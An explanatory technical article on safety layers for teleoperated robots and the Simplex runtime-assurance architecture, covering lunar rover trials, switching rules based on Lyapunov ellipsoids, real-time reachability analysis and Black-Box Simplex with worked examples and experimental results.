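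*Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control* (Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues, 1997) reports that the laser viewed the ground 1 m ahead, scanned four times a second, and had no misses and few false alarms. The rover's safe speed is limited by the need to stop within that 1 m. A hazard may appear just after a scan and go unseen for 0.25 seconds. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the rover at 0.5 m/s², it can stop within 1 m only from about 0.75 m/s or less. At 0.5 m/s it can stop in time, but it moves 12.5 cm between scans, so a narrow rock could lie between two scanned lines.

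"No misses" is a stronger result the more hazards the laser had to find. As a rule of thumb, if a detector finds all of n independent hazards, the upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after 100 hazards and 0.3% after 1,000. It applies only to the kinds of hazards that occurred in the tests.

### 0.8 failures per kilometre

In the same trials, the whole safeguarding system guided the rover over 43 km of Moon-like terrain with 0.8 failures per kilometre, or about 34 in total. If failures occurred at random and at a constant rate, the rover would have a 45% chance of completing one kilometre without a failure and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing ten.

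How well the failure rate measures safety depends on what counted as a failure, which Krotkov and colleagues don't define in the abstract that reports the rate. A rover that drives into a hole has failed at safety. If it stops in front of a harmless shadow and can't find a way on, the layer has failed at navigation but kept the vehicle intact. A computer crash may be either kind of failure, depending on whether the wheels also stop. The laser's clean record doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it covers only whether one sensor detected hazards in front of it.

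If the failures were collisions or falls, the rate would be far too high for a machine that nobody can repair. If they were needless stops, the system could be safe but would need help every 1.25 km. In a field trial on Earth, someone can walk over and free the rover, but on the Moon the driver would have to free it by radio, and any failure that needed hands-on help would end the mission.

Even if none of the 34 failures could have damaged the rover, 43 km without a dangerous failure would, by the same rule of thumb, exclude only rates above about one in 14 km at 95% confidence. To show that dangerous failures occur less than once in 1,000 km, the team would have had to drive about 3,000 km without one. Butler and Finelli found a more severe version of this problem in testing for extreme reliability. The trials showed that safeguarded driving worked well enough to be useful over long distances,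 but not that the layer would almost never let the rover come to harm.

### Drivers who can answer back

Engineers also had to decide how much authority a driver should keep. On Nomad, a rover that Carnegie Mellon and NASA's Ames Research Center drove remotely in 1997, safeguarding was optional, as Fong notes in *Collaborative Control*. The driver chose a turning radius and a speed, with or without protection. Being able to switch the safety layer off is useful when its sensors are wrong, but its guarantees hold only while it is on.

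*A Safeguarded Teleoperation Controller* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes a controller for mobile robots in unknown terrain. It supports a range of modes from direct control, in which the driver steers continuously, to supervisory control, in which the driver sets a goal and the robot works out the movements. Safeguarding has its own module, separate from those for map building, position estimation and sensor management. The controller was meant to work with many kinds of driver interface, and a separate safety module suits this because it can apply the same checks to commands from any of them.

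*Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), a later paper from Fong's group, describes a robot that can display a question on the driver's handheld screen when it meets a problem, such as "Can I drive through?" in a tight space. In an outdoor test with two robots, both also reported that they had reached a safety level. Fong and colleagues argue that drivers must sometimes be able to take a machine beyond its design limits, for example on a military mission where losing the robot is acceptable.

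They then watched eight volunteers, both novices and experts, explore a cluttered laboratory in Lausanne with one robot. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it didn't measure how safely the volunteers drove. All eight learned to control the robot well, and the novices ended up about as good at it as the experts.

Users' reactions to the safeguards varied. One complained that the robot would ask "again and again until you give in". Fong and colleagues explain that the safeguards were only protecting the robot, but could seem inflexible when someone drove fast among obstacles. Some users ignored the questions for long periods because the screen didn't let them steer and answer at the same time. They did this especially during difficult manoeuvres, when the robot was most likely to need an answer.

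Two of the eight users worked out how to get through narrow gaps: they drove at the opening, waited for the robot to ask "Can I drive through?" and answered yes. The other six never discovered this and couldn't get the robot through tight passages. The two were using the system much as its designers intended, since a person looking at a camera picture may judge a doorway better than the robot can from a few sonar readings. But they had also learned that answering yes makes the robot go, and a driver can do that without looking at the picture.

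A question of this kind weakens the safety layer's guarantee. Ratler's layer was meant to protect the rover whatever the driver wanted, so it made sense to test it with malicious drivers. If a driver can lift the restriction by answering yes, a malicious driver will always do so, and a tired one may do so out of habit. Designers can keep most of the benefit by limiting what the answer changes. For instance, a "yes" might let the robot pass closer to a door frame at walking pace, while the bumper and the emergency stop remain outside the driver's control.

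## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified backup controller

An aircraft in flight or a rod balanced on end can't stop when its safety layer finds no safe command, as a mobile robot or a lunar rover can. Its safety layer needs a controller that can keep it running. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a backup controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify is ready to take over. In every control cycle, a switching rule checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and it switches to the backup before that stops being true.

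### Upgrading a plant without stopping it

Simplex grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute. In *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems*, a progress report to the US Navy, Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues (1993) proposed guarding high-performance software with a simple, well-tested program, an approach they called analytic redundancy. The two programs may issue different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Similarly, an oxygen mask is less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but still keeps passengers alive.

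Two years later the group presented Simplex mainly as a way to upgrade the software of a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had improved the yield and quality of a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had halted production at a cost of thousands of dollars.

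The usual protection against computer failure makes upgrades harder. Three computers run the same program, and the majority output controls the plant. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the faulty output becomes the majority and controls the plant. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

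Simplex avoids the paradox because it judges a new program by its effect on the plant, so the program's output need not match the old one's. During an upgrade, the system runs the new program alongside the old one, feeds it live sensor data and monitors its output without using that output to control the plant. Once the output has settled, the new program takes control. If it then drives the plant towards a limit, the backup takes over and production continues while the programmers look for the bug.

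In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues derived the logic that picks a controller in each sampling period, the fixed interval at which the computer reads its sensors and issues a command. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, the same four authors applied the design to a machine that coats silicon wafers. The same mechanism protects aircraft, although a failed upgrade in a chip factory mostly costs money.

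### Critical and desirable properties

Sha (2001) generalised the idea in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. In the sorting example, where a slow, proven program backs up a fast, unproven one, correct order is the critical property and speed is the desirable one. To sort 1,000 items, the slow program (bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order) may need about 500,000 comparisons, while the fast one (quicksort) needs about 11,000 on average. Checking the result takes 999 comparisons, which adds less than a tenth to the fast program's average work.

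*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, presents this as an exam question. Joe is certain to get bubble sort right but has only a 50% chance of getting quicksort right. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct, slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe submits only quicksort, he is equally likely to get an A or an F. If he also has the program check quicksort's output and use bubble sort when that output is wrong, he gets an A or a B.

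Foo's presentation of Sha's paper, titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes a version without a separate check, in which bubble sort always processes quicksort's output. Bubble sort needs only one pass over a list that is already in order, so this adds little computation. But bubble sort can't restore an item that quicksort has deleted, and it never starts if quicksort runs forever. Sha's fuller version therefore lets quicksort only reorder items and gives it a time limit. A control system needs equivalents of both protections.

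Simplex also needs a task that divides in this way. Power steering does, because a mechanical linkage can turn the wheels when the power fails, and the motor only makes steering easier. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, calls the architecture useless for problems without such a division. For example, if a surgical robot were safe only when it made exactly the right cut, a simpler controller that cut less accurately could not serve as its backup.

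### One control cycle

At the start of each cycle, the computer reads the sensors and estimates the machine's state. Each controller then calculates a command. The switching rule predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would produce by the next cycle. If the backup could still keep the machine admissible from that state, the advanced controller's command goes to the motors; otherwise, the backup's command does. The rule looks ahead because the backup, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues define it, satisfies its specification only if it takes over in a state it can handle.

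Crenshaw illustrates the rule with a dot that moves at 1 m/s towards a wall 50 m from its starting point, needs 3.5 m to stop, and gets one decision per second. At 45 m, the advanced controller's command would take the dot to 46 m. The backup could stop it from there at 49.5 m, so the rule accepts the command. At 46 m, the same command would take the dot to 47 m. From there the backup could not stop it before 50.5 m, and it would hit the wall. The rule therefore switches to the backup at 46 m, and the dot stops at 49.5 m. It stops half a metre short because it gets only one decision per second. With ten, it could stop within 10 cm of the wall.

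### Keeping the backup separate and on time

Sha and colleagues run the backup and the advanced controller in separate regions of memory, so that a bug in the advanced controller cannot overwrite the backup's data. The advanced controller can communicate with the outside only through the safety unit, which contains the backup, so it cannot send commands directly to the motors. These measures still depend on the operating system. In his later paper, Sha proposes building the backup into a programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system cannot affect it.

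The backup also needs processor time when the advanced controller crashes or enters an infinite loop. In the 1995 design, the system can ensure this by counting the processor cycles that the advanced controller uses or by giving the safety unit higher priority, so that the safety unit interrupts an infinite loop whenever it has work to do.

Even with higher priority, the safety unit must wait if the advanced controller has locked data they share, such as the latest sensor readings. The operating system must therefore bound this wait, and the engineer adds the bound to the safety unit's execution time. Suppose the backup and the switching rule need 3 ms and the longest wait is 1 ms. If they start at the beginning of a 20 ms cycle, a safe command is ready after 4 ms, whatever the advanced controller does. If the advanced controller has produced no command after, say, 15 ms, the system sends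 the backup's command.

*Derivation and Application of Hard Deadlines for Real-Time Control Systems* (Shin and Kim, 1992) derives a controller's hard deadline from the physics of the machine. The deadline is the delay beyond which the system may become unstable or leave its allowed states, so a rod that falls quickly has a shorter deadline than a tank that fills slowly.

### Sha's reliability model

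Sha's case for a simple backup rests on three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs. Programmers find the first bugs easily and the last ones with great difficulty. And every budget is finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program has a third of the effort for each. A simple formula that fits the postulates gives the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing:

R = exp(−kCt/E).

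C is the program's logical complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. Sha chose the formula for its shape and did not fit it to data from software projects, so it is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting the reliability of a real program.

Let kCt = 1 and E = 10. A single version has a reliability of exp(−0.1) = 0.905. If three teams share the effort, each version has r = exp(−0.3) = 0.741. A majority vote succeeds when at least two versions are right, which happens with probability 3r² − 2r³. A recovery block instead runs one version, tests its answer and tries the next if the answer fails. With a perfect test, it fails only if all three versions do, so its reliability is 1 − (1 − r)³.

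| Design | Effort per version | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 10 | 0.905 |
| Three versions, majority vote | 3.33 | 0.833 |
| Three versions, perfect test | 3.33 | 0.983 |
| One full version and one a tenth as complex, perfect test | 5 | 0.996 |

The last row is closest to Simplex. Two equally complex versions with a perfect test would reach only 0.967. Making the second version ten times simpler raises this to 0.996 with no extra effort, so most of the gain over a single pair comes from simplicity.

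For highly reliable software, majority voting is more reliable than a single version under the formula, although according to Foo the single version is better nearly all the time. With kCt still equal to 1, the two are equally reliable, at about 0.956, when the effort E is about 22, and voting is more reliable above that. At E = 100, voting reaches 0.997 and the single version 0.990. Aircraft and power plants need reliabilities well above 0.956, so in the cases that matter most, the argument against voting depends on whether the versions fail independently.

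Different versions of a program probably don't fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random half of these and on no others. Each version then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they do so on 2.5%, ten times as often. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* concludes that the simple probability models that had some success with hardware cannot be used for diverse software. In the example with E = 100, voting has no advantage if all three versions share about 30% of each version's failures.

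Still, Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, says that all the empirical evidence points to diversity bringing some gain in reliability or safety. But nobody can say in advance how large the gain will be, and a safety case requires a numerical estimate.

The model also assumes that the test is perfect and takes no effort, which is just as generous. If the test catches only 90% of wrong answers, the three versions fall from 0.983 to 0.954, and the pair with the simple backup falls from 0.996 to 0.979. If it catches less than about 72%, the three versions do worse than a single version with the whole budget. A sorting program has a nearly perfect test, since checking the order of a list is easy. In a control system, the switching rule is the test, and most of the mathematics in Simplex goes into making it reliable.

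### The largest ellipsoid inside the limits

The machine's limits define a region of admissible states. In Simplex each limit, such as an engine's top speed, is a straight boundary, so with two variables the region is a polygon. The designer needs the smaller recoverable region inside it.

A Lyapunov function is the standard tool for finding such a region. It assigns every state a number V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the designer can show that the backup controller always decreases V, then V stays below any value it starts below, and the machine ends up at the target. For the functions Sha uses, the states with V below a fixed value form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two variables. If the whole ellipsoid lies within the limits, the backup can recover from every state in it.

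Consider a cart on a track. Its distance from the centre is x, in metres, and its velocity is v, in metres per second. The limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1. The backup pulls the cart towards the centre and damps its motion, so that

x' = v and v' = −2x − 3v,

where x' and v' are the rates of change of x and v. Take the function

V = 1.25x² + 0.5xv + 0.25v².

Its rate of change is 2.5xv + 0.5v² + (0.5x + 0.5v)v'. Substituting the backup's v' cancels every term in xv and leaves

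V' = −x² − v².

This is negative everywhere except at the centre with the cart at rest, so V always falls.

The designer looks for the largest ellipse that stays within both limits. Where x = 1, V equals 1.25 + 0.5v + 0.25v², with a minimum of 1 at v = −1. The position limit therefore allows V ≤ 1. Where v = 1, V equals 1.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, with a minimum of 0.2 at x = −0.2. The speed limit therefore allows only V ≤ 0.2. The opposite limits give the same values by symmetry, so the region is V ≤ 0.2, and the switching rule must act before the cart leaves it.

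Suppose the cart passes the centre at 0.85 m/s, which gives V = 0.18. The advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and a cycle lasts 0.05 s. By the next cycle the cart would be at x = 0.045 m and v = 0.95 m/s, with V = 0.25. The rule therefore requires switching to the backup controller now, while the cart is still inside the region.

The region leaves out many states that the backup could handle. A cart at rest half a metre from the centre has V = 0.3125, so the rule excludes it. Yet the backup would return this cart smoothly to the centre, with a peak speed of 0.25 m/s, a quarter of the limit.

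Much of this loss comes from the choice of V, which is only one of many Lyapunov functions for the same controller. The function W = x² + 0.2xv + v² also falls everywhere under this backup, and the ellipse W ≤ 0.99 lies within both limits. The table compares the two regions with the backup's actual behavior.

| State (x, v) | V ≤ 0.2 | W ≤ 0.99 | Under the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | inside | inside | returns to the centre |
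| (0.5, 0) | outside | inside | returns to the centre |
| (0.8, 0.8) | outside | outside | reaches x = 0.9, then returns |
| (0.95, 0.9) | outside | outside | breaks the position limit |

The V ellipse covers 31% of the admissible states and the W ellipse 78%. Solving the equations of motion shows that the backup can recover from about 97% of them, all but two small corners where the cart is near a limit and moving quickly towards it. An ellipse cannot fill the square of admissible states, and none that fits inside it is as much as 1% larger than W's. Designers can include some of the recoverable states that the ellipse leaves out by computing the switching point while the system runs.

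Sha finds a good function at design time by solving linear matrix inequalities, a class of optimisation problem for which efficient software exists. The software searches through the functions whose value decreases while the backup controller is running and returns the one with the largest ellipsoid inside the limits. While the machine is running, the switching rule evaluates only one short formula, so its worst-case execution time is very short.

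Foo reports that the backup's region is usually larger than the region in which the advanced controller is stable, so the backup does not restrict the advanced controller. In the cart example, whether this holds would depend on the function V. With V ≤ 0.2, the cart can never go more than 0.45 m from the centre, and an advanced controller built to use the rest of the track would keep losing control to the backup.

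### Noise, damage and slow recovery

The switching rule computes V from noisy measurements. A cart that passes the centre at 0.92 m/s has V = 0.21 and is outside the region. If the sensor reads 0.87 m/s, the rule calculates 0.19 and lets the advanced controller continue. In Lehoczky and colleagues' first experiments, in which a tilting beam had to keep a ball in position, the switching logic was very sensitive to noise, especially in the ball's velocity. They added an observer, a program that estimates such variables from the sensor readings and a model of the machine, and the system could then operate optimally over a much larger range of states.

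The equations must also still describe the machine. Suppose wear reduces the cart's damping, so that v' = −2x − v. At x = 0.1 and v = 0.77, on the edge of the region, V now rises instead of falling. The backup would still keep this cart within its limits, but the proof no longer applies. A machine with less margin for error could crash while the switching rule still classified its state as safe.

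*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the architecture to cover such changes. Its example is an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart, where damage to the cart's wheels increases friction. A monitor estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the backup even if the state is still inside the region. The backup has to tolerate a known amount of change, which makes its region harder to compute. The method assumes that every sensor and actuator works.

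Some machines have no precise model. Foo mentions chemical plants, where engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. The Simplex switching mechanism still works in such cases, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the tests used to map the region.

A Lyapunov function also doesn't determine how long recovery takes. From rest at 0.4 m, the cart needs about three seconds to come within 4 cm of the centre. A much weaker backup could pass the same kind of test but take a minute. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backups set no deadline for bringing a system back from danger. A deadline matters if the machine must be back in service by a certain time, or if a second disturbance might arrive before it has recovered from the first.

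### Inviting strangers to crash a pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a demanding test for a safety layer because the rod falls if the cart stops. By 1995, Sha and colleagues were letting audiences change the pendulum's control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. In a version with three computers, one controlled the cart while the other two watched for violations, ready to replace it. That version could survive malicious attacks by someone with full administrative control of one computer.

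Sha's group at the University of Illinois later put a pendulum online as Telelab. Visitors could submit a controller through a web page, replace the running one without stopping the pendulum, and watch the result on video. Better controllers made the pendulum move more smoothly. When a visitor submitted a faulty one, Telelab detected the worsening performance and took back control before the rod fell.

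A submitted program can affect the pendulum's rod only through its commands, and the switching rule checks every one. The safety case therefore doesn't depend on which attacks people try, unlike the case for the lunar rover, which relied on trials with malicious drivers. The protection lasts as long as the software isolation holds and the model fits the pendulum.

This protection doesn't cover the sensors. Crenshaw notes that the early pendulum could not have tolerated a faulty or corrupt sensor. If the angle sensor reports an upright rod while the rod is falling, the switching rule does not trigger a switch, and even if the backup did take over, it would apply the wrong force.

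Crenshaw also describes a diving capsule built for the US Navy, where the risk was losing communication. Four redundant control systems, each with its own advanced and backup controllers, commanded a pump that raised and lowered the capsule in a water tank. An additional safety controller was located with the component that chose between their commands, and could take over if the link to all four failed.

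### The Boeing 777

Sha's main example from industry is the flight control system of the Boeing 777. Its hardware has three parallel channels, each with three different processors, and its software has two controllers. The normal controller is new and sophisticated and gives the best handling over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. In Sha's account, the aircraft under the normal controller should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

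The two controllers fit the Simplex pattern, but Sha does not describe a switching rule that computes a recoverable region in flight and switches controllers at its boundary. The 777 supports the principle of letting a complex controller run only where a simpler one can recover, but it is weaker evidence for the method of Lyapunov functions and ellipsoids.

"Simple" also has a special meaning here. Sha calls the older control laws simple because they had been in use for over 25 years, which leaves less to verify, even if the laws themselves are intricate. Long service is valuable evidence, but it has the limits that Butler and Finelli calculated for testing. A thousand aircraft that each flew 4,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 100 million hours, a hundredth of the 10 billion that correspond to Butler and Finelli's reliability requirement. The record also covers only the control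 laws as they flew on the 747, so it can't reveal a mistake that a programmer made when coding them for the 777's computers.

Another of Sha's examples is a certification problem in airliners generally. An autopilot meets the most demanding level of the aviation software standard, but it takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify any higher than two levels below that. The whole system must still meet the top level, which is possible only if the autopilot can keep the aircraft safe when the guidance is wrong, either by switching to a backup or by correcting the command.

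## Computing the switching point while the system runs

In the cart example, the better of the two ellipses covered 78% of the admissible states, although the backup could recover from about 97% of them. The loss grows with the number of variables because a round region fills less of a box of limits in higher dimensions. The largest ball inside a cube-shaped box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten, calculated from the volumes given in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014).

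They also point out two further losses. The standard ellipsoid includes only states from which the backup never commands more force than the motor can supply, although a machine can often recover with its motor at full power. A region fixed in advance also needs a margin for the worst command the advanced controller could give in one cycle, even if the actual command is mild.

An engineer could instead simulate the backup from every point on a grid and record which points it recovers from. With 11 variables and 100 values of each, that requires 10²² simulations, which would take 317 million years at one microsecond each. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, or roughly one every 20 degrees for an angle. The machine's real state would nearly always lie between grid points.

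### Real-time reachability

Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state a system could reach. Bak and colleagues run it inside the control cycle. The switching rule starts from the state predicted for the next cycle and bounds all the states that could follow if the backup took over. The advanced controller keeps control if these bounds never cross a limit and eventually lie wholly inside the old ellipsoid. The computation can stop there because the Lyapunov proof guarantees safety once the machine is in the ellipsoid.

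The ellipse V ≤ 0.2 excludes the state where the cart is at rest half a metre from the centre. From there, the backup brings the cart inside the ellipse in about 0.45 s without taking it near either limit, so the new rule can leave the advanced controller in charge in that state.

The algorithm encloses the possible states in a box, with two opposite faces for each variable. The engineer supplies a function that bounds how fast each variable can change within a given box. The algorithm estimates how far each face could move in one time step and marks out a strip of that width next to the face. Rates inside the strip may differ from those at the face, so it bounds them again over the whole strip. It rebuilds the strip if the face might move outwards after all, or if the estimated width has doubled. Then it moves all the faces forward in time, stopping before any of them can leave its strip,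 and starts again from the new box.

As an example with a single variable, suppose the backup shrinks an error z at a rate of 2z per second, and z is now at most 1.0. In a step of 0.1 s, the upper face could move inwards by 0.2, so the strip runs from 0.8 to 1.0. The slowest rate in the strip is 1.6 per second, so z is guaranteed to be at most 0.84 after the step. Taking two steps of 0.05 s instead lowers this bound to 0.828, compared with the exact value of 0.819.

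To use this improvement, the algorithm makes a first pass with a coarse step, then halves the step and repeats until the deadline. If recovery requires z to be below 0.83, the test fails on the first pass and succeeds on the second. If the deadline falls between the two, the system switches to the backup unnecessarily, which reduces performance but not safety.

A single pass always ends, because each step covers at least half the desired time and the algorithm can rebuild a strip only a limited number of times. Long predictions are less accurate, because a box drawn around a slanted set of states includes corners that the machine can't reach, and the next step spreads those corners further. Stopping at the ellipsoid keeps the predictions short.

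Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four variables and a motor of limited force. The usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach. Their slides give the best possible improvement, estimated by simulation, as 247%, so the method obtained about 92% of the available gain. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, makes the more cautious claim that the region was over twice as large. It also reports running the computation in real time on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers.

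An algorithm that keeps improving its result until it is stopped still has no worst-case execution time for a given precision. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) made the number of repetitions depend on one precision setting, so that a system could choose the precision to suit the time left. The smallest execution-time bound obtained on an Infineon microprocessor was 32.861 ms, which would fit in a 50 ms control cycle but not a 20 ms one.

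Maderbacher and colleagues also extend the known recoverable region at runtime, using the states the system visits. They applied their method to a simulated car on a race track.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup's plan

Real-time reachability still requires a verified backup. When a system's equations and limits are linear, an engineer can compute one by solving matrix inequalities, but nonlinear systems have no comparably direct method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore allow the backup to be wrong. In each cycle, the backup must submit a complete plan, which a decision module checks before the system relies on it.

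The advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that under any disturbance the model allows, the system stays admissible while the sequence runs and while its last command then repeats forever. The sequence might end with a car parked at the roadside, or with fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles that don't intersect. The module stores each sequence it accepts and sends its first command to the motors. If it rejects a sequence, or can't finish the check in time, it sends the next command from the stored sequence.

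Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a wall 1.3 m away. It chooses a command every 0.2 s and brakes at 0.5 m/s². The advanced controller commands it to hold its speed, and the backup proposes to do that for one cycle, then brake to a stop and stay there. This takes 1.2 m (0.2 m at full speed and 1.0 m braking), so the module accepts it. One cycle later the wall is 1.1 m away. The same proposal would again need 1.2 m, so the module rejects it and sends the stored command, which is to brake. The robot stops 10 cm from the wall. It would do the same if the backup had crashed or had proposed to speed up.

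The safety proof shows by induction on the cycle number i that the stored sequence sᵢ is permanently safe from xᵢ, the state at the start of cycle i.

At the start, the engineer must supply a sequence s₀ that is permanently safe from x₀. If the robot is at rest, s₀ can be to stay at rest.

Suppose the claim holds in cycle i. The decision module either keeps sᵢ, which is permanently safe by assumption, or replaces it with a sequence that has just passed the check from the same state. It then sends the first command of the chosen sequence. Because that sequence was safe under every allowed disturbance, the next state xᵢ₊₁ is admissible and the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from there. If only one command was left, the module keeps and repeats it, as the definition requires. The claim therefore holds in cycle i + 1, and so in every cycle.

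The proof uses no property of either controller and would also hold for a module that rejected every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions that together guarantee the advanced controller's commands always reach the motors: a permanently safe continuation exists after each command, the backup always finds one, and the check accepts every permanently safe sequence. Few real backups will meet the second condition. A poor backup causes more interruptions of the advanced controller but doesn't make the system unsafe.

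### Crossing robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots spaced around a circle of radius 10, and each had to reach the opposite side. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next few seconds of motion. The team made faulty versions by cutting the optimisation short. With seven robots, at the eleventh step, the backup produced a sequence that would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The module rejected it, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

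If the robots' positions or the disturbances are uncertain, the module has to check a set of possible futures instead of a single one. This check took about 2 ms on a laptop for seven robots. The further ahead the module checks, the larger the set becomes, because a stored sequence is a fixed list of commands and can't correct errors along the way. If a robot's position and speed may each be off by 0.1, its position after 3.6 seconds may be off by 0.46. A conventional backup reads the sensors in every cycle and can correct this drift.

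The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying at 807 ft/s towards the centre of a circle. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight across. The backup controller used neural networks that compress the decision table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks choose turns for a pair of aircraft, so the team adapted them by having each aircraft respond to its closest threat. The results table compares the smallest separation under the networks alone with that under Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 ft apart.

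| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

A separation below 500 ft counts as a near mid-air collision, so the networks failed with three aircraft and with fifteen. With four, the networks were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes much less. The fifteen aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with seven aircraft, the team changed the required separation to 1,000 ft and 500 ft by editing the check. The same change would have required recomputing the networks' decision table and retraining them.

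These results apply to the model, which had no wind or sensor error. Speed is also a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds, so a single processor could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead. A 90-degree turn takes 30 seconds even at the highest rate the networks can command. Without faster code or many processors, an onboard version of the module would run out of time and keep falling back on its stored sequence.

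### Regions that depend on the path ahead

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues returned to verified backups but moved most of the reachability analysis to design time. Their paper, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describes a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. How well a backup can recover depends on how the path bends. A safe region valid for every possible bend has to be small, although the robot usually faces only a few of them.

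They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program splits the robot's possible positions and headings into cells and checks whether the backup, starting anywhere in a cell, stays within 1 m and reaches a small ellipsoid around the path. If the check fails, the program splits the cell and tries again, up to a fixed depth. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead, looks up the regions for the ranges it may meet, and uses their intersection as the recoverable region.

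The intersection leaves a gap in the proof. A robot may be able to recover in a steady left bend and also in a steady right bend, yet fail when one follows the other. While it recovers in the left bend, it can move to a state outside the region for the right bend. A stricter method would check at design time that the robot can still recover when such changes occur.

Jäger and colleagues also use two backups, both versions of the same path-following program. The slower one aims for 1 m/s and recovers from more states, while the other aims for 1.5 m/s and recovers sooner. The advanced controller can stay in control as long as either backup could recover. Once a backup has taken over, the system may switch to the faster one when that one can handle the robot's current state.

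In idealised simulations, the team reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The system intervened at an average distance of 0.439 m with both backups, 0.406 m with only the slower one and 0.392 m with only the faster one, so having both gave the advanced controller only slightly more room.

Predicting one 0.05 s cycle ahead was enough in these simulations because the simulated robot followed the same equations as the proof. The real robot's wheels slipped and its motors responded with a delay, so the team had to predict further ahead. The table gives the largest deviation from three circular tracks when the team injected faults.

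| Prediction | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

At half a second, each backup alone kept the robot within 1 m, but using both broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. According to Jäger and colleagues, these failures happened when the system switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Each extra handover relies on another prediction from the simplified equations, so adding a backup can make a real robot less safe even when it enlarges the calculated region.

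The team then tested a neural network trained to copy a human driver. In three runs on an urban track with a 0.6 s prediction, the robot stayed within 0.411 m of the path and needed about one intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end. The longest intervention lasted 1.05 s. Three runs with a fairly competent network are a much easier test than the injected faults. The 0.6 s was also tuned, since half a second had failed and only 0.75 s had worked for every combination on the circles. The team suggests including wheel slip and motor delay in the design-time analysis, which would replace this tuning with a proved margin.

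The method's clearest advantage is speed. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the switching rule took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, in a 50 ms cycle. The measured maximum doesn't rule out a slower case.

### What has to be correct

The three designs differ in which components the safety proof depends on.

| Design | May be faulty | Must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reachability | advanced controller | backup, ellipsoid, bounds on rates of change, reachability program |
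| Black-Box Simplex | advanced controller, backup | check on sequences, first stored sequence |
| Context-dependent regions | advanced controller | every backup, stored regions, estimate of the path's curvature |

All of them also need a valid model of the machine, a reliable estimate of its state, and the memory and timing protections of the original Simplex.

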